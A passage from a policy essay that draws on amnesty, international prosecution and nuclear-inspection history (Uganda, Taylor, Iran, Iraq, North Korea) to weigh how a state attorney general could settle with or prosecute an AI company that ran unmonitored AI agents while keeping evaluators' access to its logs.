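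| What must it do? | Restore monitoring and let the evaluator read the logs for two years |
| What voids the deal? | A deliberate or important omission, destruction of records, an early end to the evaluator's access, or another unmonitored group |
| Who decides? | A judge or an arbitrator named in the agreement, within 60 days of a complaint |

Companies usually ask for a release from all claims "arising from" an incident, which is a blanket amnesty that covers even acts the enforcer has not yet heard about. If the release instead lists the acts it covers, the company can still be prosecuted for anything it leaves off, so it has a reason to make the list complete. Deliberate deception of inspectors, such as deleting logs or giving an evaluator false records, is the nearest equivalent here to an atrocity. An enforcer should leave it out of the deal, because forgiving it would teach other developers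 that they can safely deceive inspectors.

A settlement with a company often implicitly protects its executives as well, because the case ends and nobody investigates further. Mallinder found that state officials were more likely than rebels to receive amnesty without conditions, and executives who negotiate for their company have a similar advantage. Separate terms for individuals help because an engineer's interests differ from the company's. Someone who was told to switch off the monitoring may be willing to say who gave the order if doing so protects them and the company's silence would not. Competition authorities use the same approach against cartels. Colombia's distinction between ordinary members and those most responsible is worth copying, with easy terms for junior staff and harder ones for whoever made the decision.

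**Disclosure.** The formula for South African applicants also shows why a company might refuse a lenient offer. Suppose a company thinks it has an even chance of paying SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation. Staying silent then costs it $500,000 on average. If disclosure would create a one in ten chance of losing a $20 million lawsuit to a victim, disclosing costs $2 million on average, and the company will stay silent even if the attorney general offers to waive the whole fine. An attorney general cannot prevent victims from suing, as South Africa's parliament could.

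The enforcer can change that calculation in two ways. It can make disclosure less risky for the company by keeping the detailed records confidential and publishing a summary, although victims then learn less. Or it can ask a court to order the company to produce the same records, which removes most of the benefit of hiding them. Before signing, the enforcer should also find out whether other states or the European Commission intend to act, and invite them to join the agreement. Otherwise the company may behave as the Macedonian guerrillas did. However the company discloses, the enforcer should check its account against evidence from another source, such as a former employee's recollection or a cloud provider's billing records.

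The amnesty's conditions should be specific enough for an outsider to recognise a breach. For example, they should set a date by which the evaluator must have the logs, because a requirement of "good faith cooperation" could be disputed for years. An honest mistake in the company's disclosures should not end the agreement if the company corrects it promptly, because a company that would lose its amnesty by admitting an error is likely to hide it. If a serious breach voids the agreement, the original penalty should apply again, and the enforcer should be free to use whatever the company disclosed.

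The amnesty's terms should say who decides whether the company has breached them. Resolution 2118, on Syria's chemical weapons, left that question open, and Russia later used its veto to block penalties. If an attorney general can declare a breach alone, the company may be too frightened to disclose anything. If the company can dispute every finding indefinitely, it will never face the penalty. A judge or arbitrator with a deadline avoids both problems. The evaluator should supply the facts but not make the ruling, because it needs the company's goodwill.

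It also matters who approves the settlement. The people who benefited from El Salvador's second amnesty controlled the parliament that passed it. An attorney general negotiating privately with a large local employer faces some of the same pressure. A court hearing where victims and the company's rivals can object would make a weak agreement harder to pass off as a strong one.

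## Deciding when to prosecute

Even if a settlement's terms are good, a violator also wants to know whether it will be prosecuted later. In the case of the unmonitored AI agents, the attorney general can sue now, file a suit and ask the court to pause it, negotiate for the logs while keeping the right to sue later, or permanently give up the claim. A suit under SB 53 is civil, but the choice of timing is much the same as in a criminal case.

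| Timing | Why the violator might cooperate | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecute now | To earn a lighter penalty | Whatever it reveals may strengthen the case |
| Open a case and suspend it | To keep the case suspended | It doubts that the enforcer can or will keep its word |
| Bargain now, prosecute later | To gain time and lighter treatment for what it discloses | It expects the later case whatever it does |
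| Never prosecute | It can disclose safely | It loses nothing by stopping |

The third option is the easiest to get wrong. A violator that knows which acts a later case will cover can safely be open about the rest, but one that fears the case will cover everything may destroy records in the meantime.

### Leaders with nowhere to go

The best statistical evidence on how violators respond to the prospect of prosecution concerns dictators. When Idi Amin lost control of Uganda in 1979, he fled abroad and lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia until he died. In 2011 several states offered Muammar Gaddafi of Libya refuge, but he fought on until rebels killed him. Daniel Krcmaric, a political scientist at Northwestern University, attributes the difference to Augusto Pinochet's arrest in London in 1998, the first time a foreign state had arrested a former leader for international crimes.

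Krcmaric (2018), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, compared "culpable" leaders, who had presided over atrocities, with other leaders. Before 1998 the two groups went into exile at almost the same rate. Since then, culpable leaders have been about six times less likely to do so.

Krcmaric's *The Price of Justice* (2014), an early draft of the research, follows national leaders year by year from 1960 to 2010 and counts a leader as culpable once state forces begin a campaign that deliberately kills at least 1,000 noncombatants. It controls for how intense the fighting was, how often people tried to overthrow the leader, whether the country was a democracy and how closely it sided with the West. The draft finds that, among civil wars that began in 1998 or later, a war was about half as likely to end on any given day if a culpable leader was in power.

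Prosecution can lengthen wars, but it may also deter atrocities. In his dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma* (2015), Krcmaric found leaders about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities after 1998 than before. He attributes both effects to the loss of a safe exit, which gives leaders who have committed atrocities a reason to keep fighting and those who have not a reason to avoid them. His later book illustrates the deterrent effect with Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso, who faced an uprising in 2014, did not order a massacre, and found refuge in Ivory Coast, according to *Consequences of the Threat of Prosecution* (2021), a review by the former American diplomat Joyce Leader.

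The finding on atrocities is less secure than those on exile and war length. It compares two periods, and much else changed between them, including the end of the Cold War. To check whether that change explained his results on exile and war length, Krcmaric restricted the earlier period to 1989–1997, and culpability still made no difference before 1998.

The result on war length is also weak because it rests on 94 pairs of governments and rebel groups after 1998, and culpable leaders' wars may already have been somewhat longer before then. The draft's estimates are −0.65 for the later period and −0.23 for the earlier one. By a rough calculation, the gap between them is about 1.3 times its standard error, and researchers usually want about two. The same calculation for exile gives about 2.3. So there is fairly good evidence that culpable leaders stopped going into exile, but only suggestive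 evidence that their wars became longer as a result.

Exile has not disappeared either. Krcmaric, in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, named Bashar al-Assad as a leader who preferred to cling to power, but Assad eventually flew to Moscow. Myungjung Kim's 2024 working paper on rebel commanders argues that those responsible for abuses now find exile more appealing because amnesty at home has become harder to get, and that they choose places where arrest is unlikely. Guilty leaders can still leave, but they need a host that Western governments cannot easily pressure.

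### Open cases and peace talks

Krcmaric measured a general fear of prosecution, while Alyssa Prorok's *The (In)compatibility of Peace and Justice?* (2017) examined the involvement of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in particular wars, using data on civil conflicts from 2002 to 2013. She found that the court's active involvement made a war less likely to end, but only where its leaders faced relatively little risk of punishment at home. A leader who expects his successors to execute him already has a strong reason to keep fighting, and might even prefer imprisonment in The Hague. The court tends to get involved in the worst wars, which might be hard to end anyway, but Prorok's result held after she adjusted for this.

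A company already facing ruinous private lawsuits has, on its lawyers' advice, stopped talking freely, so a state suit will do little to change what it discloses. The suit matters more to a company that faces no other serious threat, which is also the company most likely to be letting evaluators in.

Other studies disagree about how the International Criminal Court (ICC) affects wars. *Accountability for Atrocities* (Esala and Peters, 2026) reviewed sixteen studies of whether justice measures help to prevent renewed war. One found that ICC warrants did not discourage mediation or stop the parties from signing agreements, but did make a lasting negotiated settlement less likely. Another found no link between international trials and whether wars ended. A third found that violence fell after the court intervened in Congo, Uganda, Sudan and Libya, but not in Nigeria or Kenya. The court has opened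 few investigations and held fewer trials, so each result depends on a few wars. The study of warrants still suggests that an AI safety violator's willingness to sign an agreement after a prosecutor has filed charges is weak evidence that it will cooperate for long.

### Sudan's expulsion of the aid agencies

On 4 March 2009 the ICC issued an arrest warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, on charges of war crimes and crimes against humanity in Darfur. *Tough choices for agencies expelled from Darfur* (Kleinman, 2009) reports that Sudan revoked the licences of ten foreign aid organisations the same day, then expelled three more over the next few days and disbanded three Sudanese groups. The expelled agencies had provided health services to 1.5 million people, water and sanitation to 1.16 million and food to 1.1 million.

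Sudan's ambassador to Kenya accused the agencies of using their permission to work in Sudan "to conduct investigations and pass information to the ICC" (Global Issues, *POLITICS-SUDAN*, 2009). The agencies denied it (Los Angeles Times, *Food disaster looms in Darfur, aid team warns*). Sudan did not let them back in, though within months it admitted sister organisations of several of them.

The court's investigators had worked from outside Darfur, so the prosecutor had no access of his own to lose. Sudan instead retaliated against people within its reach, whose work the prosecutor did not run and could not protect. An enforcer that considers only its own inspectors will therefore underestimate the harm that retaliation could do. If California's attorney general prosecuted an AI company, the company might retaliate against outside testers of its models, such as METR's staff or a British institute.

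The warrant did not lead to Bashir's arrest. He stayed in power for another ten years and visited friendly governments, which declined to detain him. His own generals overthrew him in 2019 and kept him in Sudan. The warrant limited his travel and put the accusation on record, and it may have restrained some violence, but it harmed the people of Darfur immediately. The prosecutor had announced his request for a warrant eight months before the judges issued it, which was enough time for aid donors to arrange other suppliers and for Sudan to plan its response.

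### Uganda's rebels and the suspended case that never came

The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group notorious for abducting children, fought Uganda's government from the late 1980s. The government first tried amnesty, passing a law in 2000 that covered any fighter who surrendered. It then asked the International Criminal Court to investigate, a request made public in January 2004. In October 2005 the court unsealed arrest warrants for the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and four of his commanders.

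*Amnesties and International Indictments* (Broache, 2010) compared violence in northern Uganda before and after an amnesty, a referral to the International Criminal Court, and the unsealing of the court's warrants. The amnesty had no discernible effect, and may have led commanders to attack more to prevent or punish desertion. Violence rose significantly after the referral and fell for a time after the warrants were unsealed. One possible reason is that commanders learn from a referral that prosecution is coming but not who will be charged, so all of them have reason to fear it and none can yet be isolated.

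This is only one war, however, and other things were changing. Sudan, which had armed Kony's fighters, made peace with its own southern rebels in January 2005. Kony's fighters began moving to Congo later that year, and some of the violence in northern Uganda moved with them.

Peace talks between Uganda and Joseph Kony's rebels opened in Juba, in southern Sudan, in 2006, and the ICC's warrants for Kony and his commanders became the main obstacle. Uganda offered to try the commanders in its own courts and to ask the UN Security Council to suspend the ICC case once Kony had signed. The Council can suspend a case for twelve months at a time. Kony wanted the warrants dealt with first. He failed to appear for the signing in April 2008, and that December Uganda and its neighbours attacked his camps. His fighters killed hundreds of Congolese villagers in the following weeks.

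The warrants may have helped to bring Kony to the talks, but they made it harder for him to finish them. Uganda could not have given him what he wanted, because suspending the case was up to the Security Council, which would have had to renew the suspension every year. Suspending a case works as an incentive only if the enforcer offering it can keep the case suspended.

### Charles Taylor's exile

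Charles Taylor, Liberia's president, backed rebels who committed atrocities in neighbouring Sierra Leone. A UN-backed court there secretly indicted him in March 2003 and made the indictment public in June, the day he arrived in Ghana for peace talks. Ghana let him fly home. Rebels then attacked Liberia's capital, and in August Taylor resigned and accepted asylum in Nigeria. The war ended that month.

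Human Rights Watch's *Shortchanging Justice Carries High Price* (2009) uses the cases of Taylor, Slobodan Milosevic of Serbia and the Ugandan rebels to argue that an indictment can help negotiations by "marginalizing and stigmatizing an abusive leader". Taylor did lose his place at the talks, and the remaining parties reached an agreement. But he also had a safe place to go, as Krcmaric's theory requires, and he might not have left without it.

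Nigeria's president, Olusegun Obasanjo, had said publicly that he would not turn Taylor over to an international court. Krcmaric recounts that pressure on Obasanjo grew until President George W. Bush refused to meet him while Taylor remained at large. Nigeria gave Taylor up in 2006, and the court later sentenced him to fifty years in prison.

For Liberia, this order of events was close to ideal. By the time Taylor was arrested, the country had a large UN peacekeeping force and an elected president, who had herself asked Nigeria to hand him over. But the arrest made later negotiations harder, because every ruler could see what had happened to a man who had accepted exile. Gaddafi had reason to doubt the offers he received in 2011, though after four decades in power he might have refused them anyway. The Center for Victims of Torture's *Expert Voices* instead treats Taylor's case as grounds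 for hope that Russia will one day give up Assad.

The court in Sierra Leone broke no promise, because the promise came from Nigeria, which could not withstand pressure from stronger governments. An AI company considering a settlement will likewise ask who else could still bring a case. An attorney general who intends to sue later should say so at the start and list the acts in question. Suing after promising not to would win one case but weaken every later offer. In the earlier invented example, settling cost 6 and punishing cost 10, so if companies stopped believing such promises, each similar case would cost 4 more than necessary.

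### Trials and amnesties years apart

Some scholars think countries do best by using both trials and amnesties. Olsen, Payne and Reiter (2009), in *Does Transitional Justice Work?*, examined 91 transitions from authoritarian rule between 1970 and 2004. Trials alone and amnesties alone made no measurable difference to democracy or human rights, and truth commissions alone were associated with worse results. Countries that combined trials with amnesties improved, with or without a truth commission.

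*The Justice Balance* (Olsen, Payne and Reiter, 2010) suggests two ways in which combining trials with amnesties works. After a regime collapses, the new government can afford some trials but not thousands, so it prosecutes some people and excuses the rest. Where the old rulers negotiated their departure, they could still overthrow the new government, so amnesty comes first. The paper argues that this delay gives courts time to become strong enough to hold trials later.

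The same three scholars helped to test this idea again with better data, and the new results did not support it. Dancy and colleagues found that trials and amnesties help with different rights. They also looked for an extra benefit from using both, but found a small negative effect on protection from torture and killing and no effect on civil and political rights. Of the 111 transitions they studied, 28 had both trials and amnesties, and 32 had neither.

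The benefits were also small. Ten prosecutions were associated with an improvement of about 0.3 points on a 0-to-8 scale of protection from state violence, and ten guilty verdicts with about 0.6. For comparison, the outbreak of a civil war was associated with a fall of about 1.4 points. The larger gain from verdicts is a reason to wait to prosecute until the evidence is strong enough to convict.

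They also found no significant link between starting prosecutions and mass killing the following year, which bears on the main argument for delay, that early trials provoke violence. But governments tend to prosecute when they feel safe, so this does not show that a weak government could have prosecuted without harm.

Nobody has yet shown that amnesty followed by trials works better than either alone, but individual countries show that the sequence is possible. Argentina passed eight amnesties between 1983 and 1990. One, in 1986, set a deadline for bringing new cases against the military, and victims responded by filing more cases. Congress annulled the main amnesty laws in 2003, and courts have since convicted more than a thousand people. In South Africa, however, prosecutors took up only a handful of the cases they received, which shows how easily postponed trials can end up never happening.

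This evidence gives attorneys general little reason to delay suing AI companies where the law already compels disclosure. An attorney general can sue at once over a missing incident report, because the company must keep reporting whether or not it resents the suit. The case for delay applies only to matters that only an invited evaluator can see. Even then, the attorney general should set a date for deciding whether to sue and write it into the agreement.

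### Charging people and sparing the company

A prosecutor might try to protect evaluators' access by charging the individuals responsible instead of the company. The company could keep its customers and its evaluators, and those individuals would still be held accountable. SB 53's fines apply only to large developers, so a case against an individual would need a different law, such as one against fraud or destroying evidence.

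How a prosecution affects evaluators' access to a company depends on who is charged. The executives who decide whether evaluators may stay are also the people most likely to have approved a serious violation, and charging one of them gives that executive a personal reason to end the access. Charging a junior engineer doesn't give executives that reason, but it frightens the staff whom evaluators interview. METR's assessment of Anthropic relied on about fifteen interviews, and few employees would speak freely if a colleague had just been arrested.

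Under American law, a person can refuse to give testimony that would incriminate them, but a company can't withhold records for that reason. Charging individuals early therefore limits the prosecutor's access to testimony more than to documents. It is better to compel the company's records first, then offer junior staff immunity in exchange for testimony, and only then decide whether to charge whoever gave the orders.

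A company may also be happy to see one employee take the blame. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, American prosecutors agreed in January 2021 to defer a fraud charge against Boeing. That October they indicted Mark Forkner, a former chief technical pilot at the company, on charges of deceiving regulators. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

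Charging individuals is least likely to endanger inspectors' access when the accused has left the company or has no say over access, and when the offence is deceiving inspectors. Evaluators depend on honest records, so a company that wants its evaluator's findings believed has some reason to accept a prosecution for deception.

### Keeping a later case possible

Delaying prosecution does little harm if the evidence survives. In Syria, sarin in the soil broke down within weeks, but the government's paper archive lasted until inspectors could read it more than a decade later. Evidence about AI agents is mostly digital and can be lost through routine practices that nobody thinks about. Companies delete logs to save storage or protect users' privacy. They also retire old models, and an investigator needs an agent's weights, instructions and tools to rerun it. Engineers often change employers,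 and they forget details.

Internal messages may be the first evidence to be lost. In Epic Games' antitrust case against Google, the judge found in 2023 that Google had let employees' chats be deleted automatically after 24 hours when it should have kept them. He told the jury it could assume the lost messages would have hurt Google's case.

In the United States, a party must generally keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. The attorney general can make a lawsuit foreseeable by sending a letter, which costs almost nothing. The letter should identify the agents and dates, and ask for logs, model versions, configuration files and staff messages. A company may treat the letter as the start of a prosecution and become more guarded. Sending one to every developer after any serious incident would make the letters routine and less alarming.

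A court order is stronger, since ignoring it is punishable in itself. In May 2025 a judge hearing the New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to erase. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy commitments. Its duty to keep new logs ended that September. An order limited to the logs of a company's internal agents would avoid most of the privacy conflict, because few of those logs contain customers' conversations.

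Copies held outside the company are also useful. Federal law lets officials require a cloud or communications provider to keep records for 90 days, renewable once, while they seek a court order. The company could also give a court a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The court would learn nothing about the contents, but the company could not later edit the logs without being caught.

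Prosecutors should use an evaluator's own notes only as a last resort. If an evaluator's files regularly appear in lawsuits, fewer companies will let it in. Sudan, for example, expelled aid workers because it believed, or pretended to believe, that they were collecting evidence. The evaluator's contract should specify what it would hand over and when, so that a subpoena surprises no one.

The right to sue can also expire. War crimes have no time limit before the ICC, which is one reason prosecutors there can wait decades. The usual federal limit for fines and most crimes is five years. California generally gives the state one year to sue for a penalty set by statute, and SB 53 does not set a longer period, so a court could hold that an attorney general has only a year. In the draft settlement for the unmonitored agents, the company promises to let the evaluator read its logs for two years.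 Without a clause extending the deadline to sue, the company could cut off the evaluator's access in the thirteenth month and argue that it was too late to sue for the fine.

The remedy is a tolling agreement, in which the company agrees that the time limit stops running while the settlement is in force. The attorney general should get it signed before negotiations begin, because a company that expects the deadline to pass has a reason to negotiate slowly. If the company refuses, the attorney general can file the suit within the year and ask the judge to pause it.

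## Keeping leverage after a settlement

A tolling agreement preserves the attorney general's right to sue, but it deters the company only if the company thinks a suit is likely. Eighteen months after signing, the company can still dismiss the evaluator at any time, but the lawyers who prepared the case may have left, and a newly elected attorney general may not want to reopen a predecessor's case.

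Leverage over states shrinks in a similar way. A government that threatens force has to send ships and aircraft, and it can't keep them in position for years. Governments that imposed sanctions together become less united after lifting them, because their companies sign new contracts and lobby to protect those contracts. The violator's remaining secrets also become more valuable to it. A company that has handed over most of its internal messages will guard the few that implicate its chief executive, and Assad presumably valued his undeclared bombs more once he had given up 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

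### Keeping something to withhold

A company that cares only about money has no reason to break a settlement as long as

d × W > G

where d is the chance that the enforcer detects the breach, W is what the enforcer can still collect or withhold, and G is what the company gains by breaking the deal. Suppose the company would save $300,000 by secretly dropping the monitoring of some agents, and the evaluator has an even chance of noticing. W must then be more than $600,000. A suspended fine of $1 million is enough.

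If the attorney general forgives a quarter of the fine every six months, only $500,000 remains after the first year. The expected cost of cheating is then $250,000, less than the company would save, so the fine no longer deters cheating in the second year. Keeping the whole fine suspended until the last day avoids this.

Staged rewards are more useful for reassuring a violator that doubts the enforcer's word. After Libyan agents bombed an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988, Libya agreed to pay up to $10 million for each of the 270 people killed. It would pay $4 million per victim when the UN lifted its sanctions, $4 million when the United States lifted its sanctions, and $2 million when the United States removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The United States was late with the last step, and Libya withheld the final payment until a wider settlement in 2008. An attorney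 general could likewise offer lighter reporting duties after each good year while keeping the full suspended fine in place.

Officials still have to decide to collect a suspended fine, and they often put this off. American environmental settlements reduce the problem with stipulated penalties, sums a polluter agrees in advance to pay for each day it misses a deadline. These automatic triggers work well for facts that nobody can dispute, such as whether the logs arrived by 1 March, but questions of intent, such as whether the company deliberately left out a message, need a judge or arbitrator.

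### A ladder of penalties

Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, proposed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators should arrange their enforcement measures as a pyramid. Persuasion is at the base, followed by warning letters, civil fines, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and loss of the licence. The regulator starts at the base, moves up if the company refuses to cooperate, and moves back down when it cooperates.

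Ayres and Braithwaite argue that companies know a regulator with only one drastic penalty will rarely dare to use it. If the regulator has a range of penalties, it can respond to a small breach with a small penalty, and companies cooperate early because they can see that harsher penalties will follow if they don't. Ayres and Braithwaite also propose giving a public-interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations and the right to sue. In an AI settlement, the group could then sue even if the attorney general's office had lost interest.

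Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, two British scholars of regulation, object that starting with persuasion is a mistake when a single violation could be catastrophic. They add that regulators can find it hard to return to persuasion after punishing a company, because punishment damages trust. An enforcer should therefore start with a stronger response to a company that deceived its evaluator than to one that sent its logs a week late. California also has few ways to escalate, since SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million and little else. The European Commission can go much further, up to requiring a company to withdraw a model from the market.

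### The 2015 deal with Iran

Iran's nuclear dispute is a well-documented case of what happens to leverage after a settlement. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006 for not cooperating with an investigation into undeclared nuclear work, and the Council then imposed several rounds of sanctions. In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China.

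The deal limited uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope used in reactors and bombs. Power plants need a few percent and weapons about 90 percent. Iran agreed that for fifteen years it would enrich to no more than 3.67 percent and hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It also applied the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors ask to visit undeclared sites. Inspectors could also monitor the workshops that made Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

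Iran had to scale back its nuclear programme before it got sanctions relief. It shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and removed some 13,000 centrifuges. The UN, the European Union and the United States lifted their main nuclear sanctions in January 2016, after the IAEA had confirmed these steps.

The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal knew that Russia or China could veto any new sanctions, so they arranged for the old sanctions to return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any party to the deal could, after a dispute procedure of about five weeks, notify the Council that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments. The Council then had thirty days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, and any permanent member that wanted them back could veto it.

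This snapback had drawbacks. It could only restore all the UN sanctions at once, so it was ill-suited to small breaches. In 2016, Iran twice slightly exceeded its limit on heavy water, which some reactors use, and the other parties settled for having it ship the excess abroad. The right to use snapback also expired in October 2025, whatever Iran had done by then. Finally, Iran had stated in the deal that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments, including the extra inspections.

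President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. His argument was partly about leverage. Iran had received its money early, while the limits on its programme would expire, and the deal did not cover its missiles. But the restored American sanctions punished foreign companies that traded with Iran, so European firms left Iran even though their governments stayed in the deal. A European payment channel set up to keep trade going completed only one transaction.

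In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback anyway. Nearly every other member of the Security Council said a country that had left the deal could not use its enforcement clause. When the Trump administration declared the UN sanctions restored, almost nobody else acted on the declaration.

### How Iran reduced inspection

Iran did not end inspections all at once. It reduced them in steps, usually after something it could present as a provocation.

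| Date | What happened first | What Iran did |
|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had followed voluntarily |
| January 2016 | The UN, EU and United States lifted sanctions | Applied the protocol again and accepted extra monitoring |
| May 2018 | The United States left the deal | Kept inspections going |
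| February 2021 | American sanctions continued, and assassins had killed a leading Iranian nuclear scientist | Stopped applying the protocol and kept the recordings from IAEA cameras |
| June 2022 | The board criticised Iran over uranium traces at undeclared sites | Removed 27 cameras |
| September 2023 | Western governments criticised Iran at a board meeting | Barred several of the most experienced inspectors |
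| June 2025 | The board found Iran in non-compliance, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites | Suspended cooperation with the IAEA |
| November 2025 | UN sanctions had returned, and the board demanded an account of Iran's uranium | Cancelled a September plan for restoring inspections |

After the strikes in June 2025, Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure on 28 August. They offered to delay the return of UN sanctions for up to six months if Iran restored access, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a plan for resuming inspections, but the three governments did not think this was enough. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four of the Security Council's fifteen votes, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

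Russia and China reject that outcome as unlawful, and China was Iran's main oil customer. The reversed vote had stopped both countries from blocking the sanctions but couldn't make either country apply them.

### Separating sanctions, strikes and the American exit

Several of these events happened close together, so no one can say exactly how much of the lost access each one caused. The order of events still rules out some explanations.

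Inspections continued at full strength for almost three years after the American exit, but the exit removed Iran's main reason for limiting its enrichment. Iran waited a year, then announced its first cuts to compliance in May 2019, days after Washington stopped letting several countries buy Iranian oil without penalty. That timing suggests the loss of income mattered more than the announcement of the exit. Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel, so sabotage also played a part. But Iran had kept to 3.67 percent until the exit, and it is hard to see how it would have accumulated hundreds of kilograms at 60 percent with the deal intact.

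Each time its board criticized Iran, the IAEA lost some access, including the 27 cameras, but inspectors could still count the uranium itself. Even the finding of non-compliance on 12 June 2025 does not seem to have closed Iran's sites to inspectors. Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026) records that Israel attacked one day after the finding. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), inspectors were due to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began.

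The strikes had by far the largest effect. They damaged or destroyed the three enrichment plants known to be working, and Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. In the earlier comparison of expected harm, x (the share of access an enforcer expects to lose) was small for a critical resolution and close to one for the bombing.

Inspectors lost access to the bombed sites three months before UN sanctions returned, so the sanctions cannot explain that loss. The threat of restoring sanctions, known as snapback, seems to have led Iran to agree to the Cairo plan for inspections. Carrying out the threat probably helped to end the plan, which Iran had warned would not survive snapback. The European governments could not have waited much longer, since their right to use snapback would have expired three weeks later.

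By 2026, the Security Council had no comparable threat left. In September, the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Council again. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) notes that new penalties are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them. The earlier sanctions were already back in force, at least on paper, so Iran had little more to lose at the Council by refusing.

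### Can inspections resume under threat?

In November 2026, about eighteen months after inspectors last saw the bombed sites, the IAEA still could not say where Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent was. Iran held 440.9 kilograms of it before the strikes, which IAEA director general Rafael Grossi has said could be enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA's guidelines call for checking such material every month. The agency also did not know the exact location of the Isfahan plant its inspectors never reached, or whether it held any nuclear material. The only site it inspected that autumn was the undamaged Bushehr power station, which uses Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent.

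Inspections had seemed close to resuming in June 2026. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran again in February, and in mid-June Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum on ending the fighting. Grossi expected inspections to go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). But Trump said he might resume military action if he disliked how Iran carried out the memorandum (RFE/RL, *Trump Says US Could Start 'Dropping Bombs' If Iran Doesn't 'Behave'*). Fighting resumed within weeks, and in July Trump declared the ceasefire over (Xinhua, *Iran's MPs urge decisive stance on U.S. "ending" peace MoU*, 2026).

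Iran argues that it cannot admit inspectors while the United States threatens to bomb what they inspect. The United States sits on the IAEA's board and receives its reports, and it has offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran told other governments in November that nobody could guarantee that inspection data would not guide further attacks. It says it is committed to resuming full inspections once conditions allow.

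The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this "stonewalling". In a joint statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, they said Grossi had found no technical reason to keep inspectors out, and that the choice was Iran's. Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was Iran's legal obligation (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). Iran's safeguards agreement, the treaty that requires these inspections, does not depend on the 2015 deal and has no exception for war.

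Iran's fear has some basis. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that their spies had worked under cover of UN inspections in Iraq, and a report giving the uranium's new location would help anyone planning to bomb it. But some of Iran's conditions have little to do with safety. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, will not admit inspectors until the IAEA condemns the attacks, though a condemnation would not protect any building. Eslami's earlier demand was more reasonable. Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) reports that in August he asked for an agreed protocol for inspecting damaged sites in wartime.

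The two sides could build on the IAEA's proposal. The agency acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation and suggests "incremental steps" towards normal inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran might, for example, first report how much uranium survived without giving its location. The United States could promise not to bomb sites under inspection, although after July Iran would have little reason to believe it. A threat can persuade a violator to admit inspectors only if the violator expects that admitting them will make it safer. Assad had reason to expect that in September 2013, but Iran has much less, because Israel and the United States bombed its sites while it was still admitting inspectors.

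### Iraq, North Korea and Libya

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. The Council promised to end the ban on Iraqi exports once Iraq had done so. American officials undermined that promise by suggesting that sanctions would stay as long as Saddam Hussein ruled. In March 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said openly that the United States did not agree that disarmament alone should end them. Iraq repeatedly blocked inspectors, and they left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes.

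American investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion concluded that it had secretly destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. Because it did so without witnesses, Iraq could not prove it. Saddam obstructed inspectors partly because full cooperation offered him little and partly because he wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. Obstructing them blocked the access that could have shown the world he had disarmed.

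North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium production under IAEA inspection. In return, it was to receive two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until they were ready. In October 2002, American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil shipments stopped soon afterwards. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had been monitoring about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for several bombs. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

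The Americans had good reason to stop sending oil to a government that was cheating. But North Korea was getting the oil in exchange for the plutonium freeze, so withholding it over the uranium put the freeze at risk. Slowing work on the power reactors might have been a safer penalty, though North Korea might have left anyway. It faced little punishment when it did leave, since the Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006.

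Libya, by contrast, received most of what it had been offered. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi announced he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. In 2004 American and British experts removed the nuclear equipment, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions. In 2011 Gaddafi's forces attacked an uprising, NATO bombed them with the Security Council's authorisation, and rebels overthrew and killed him.

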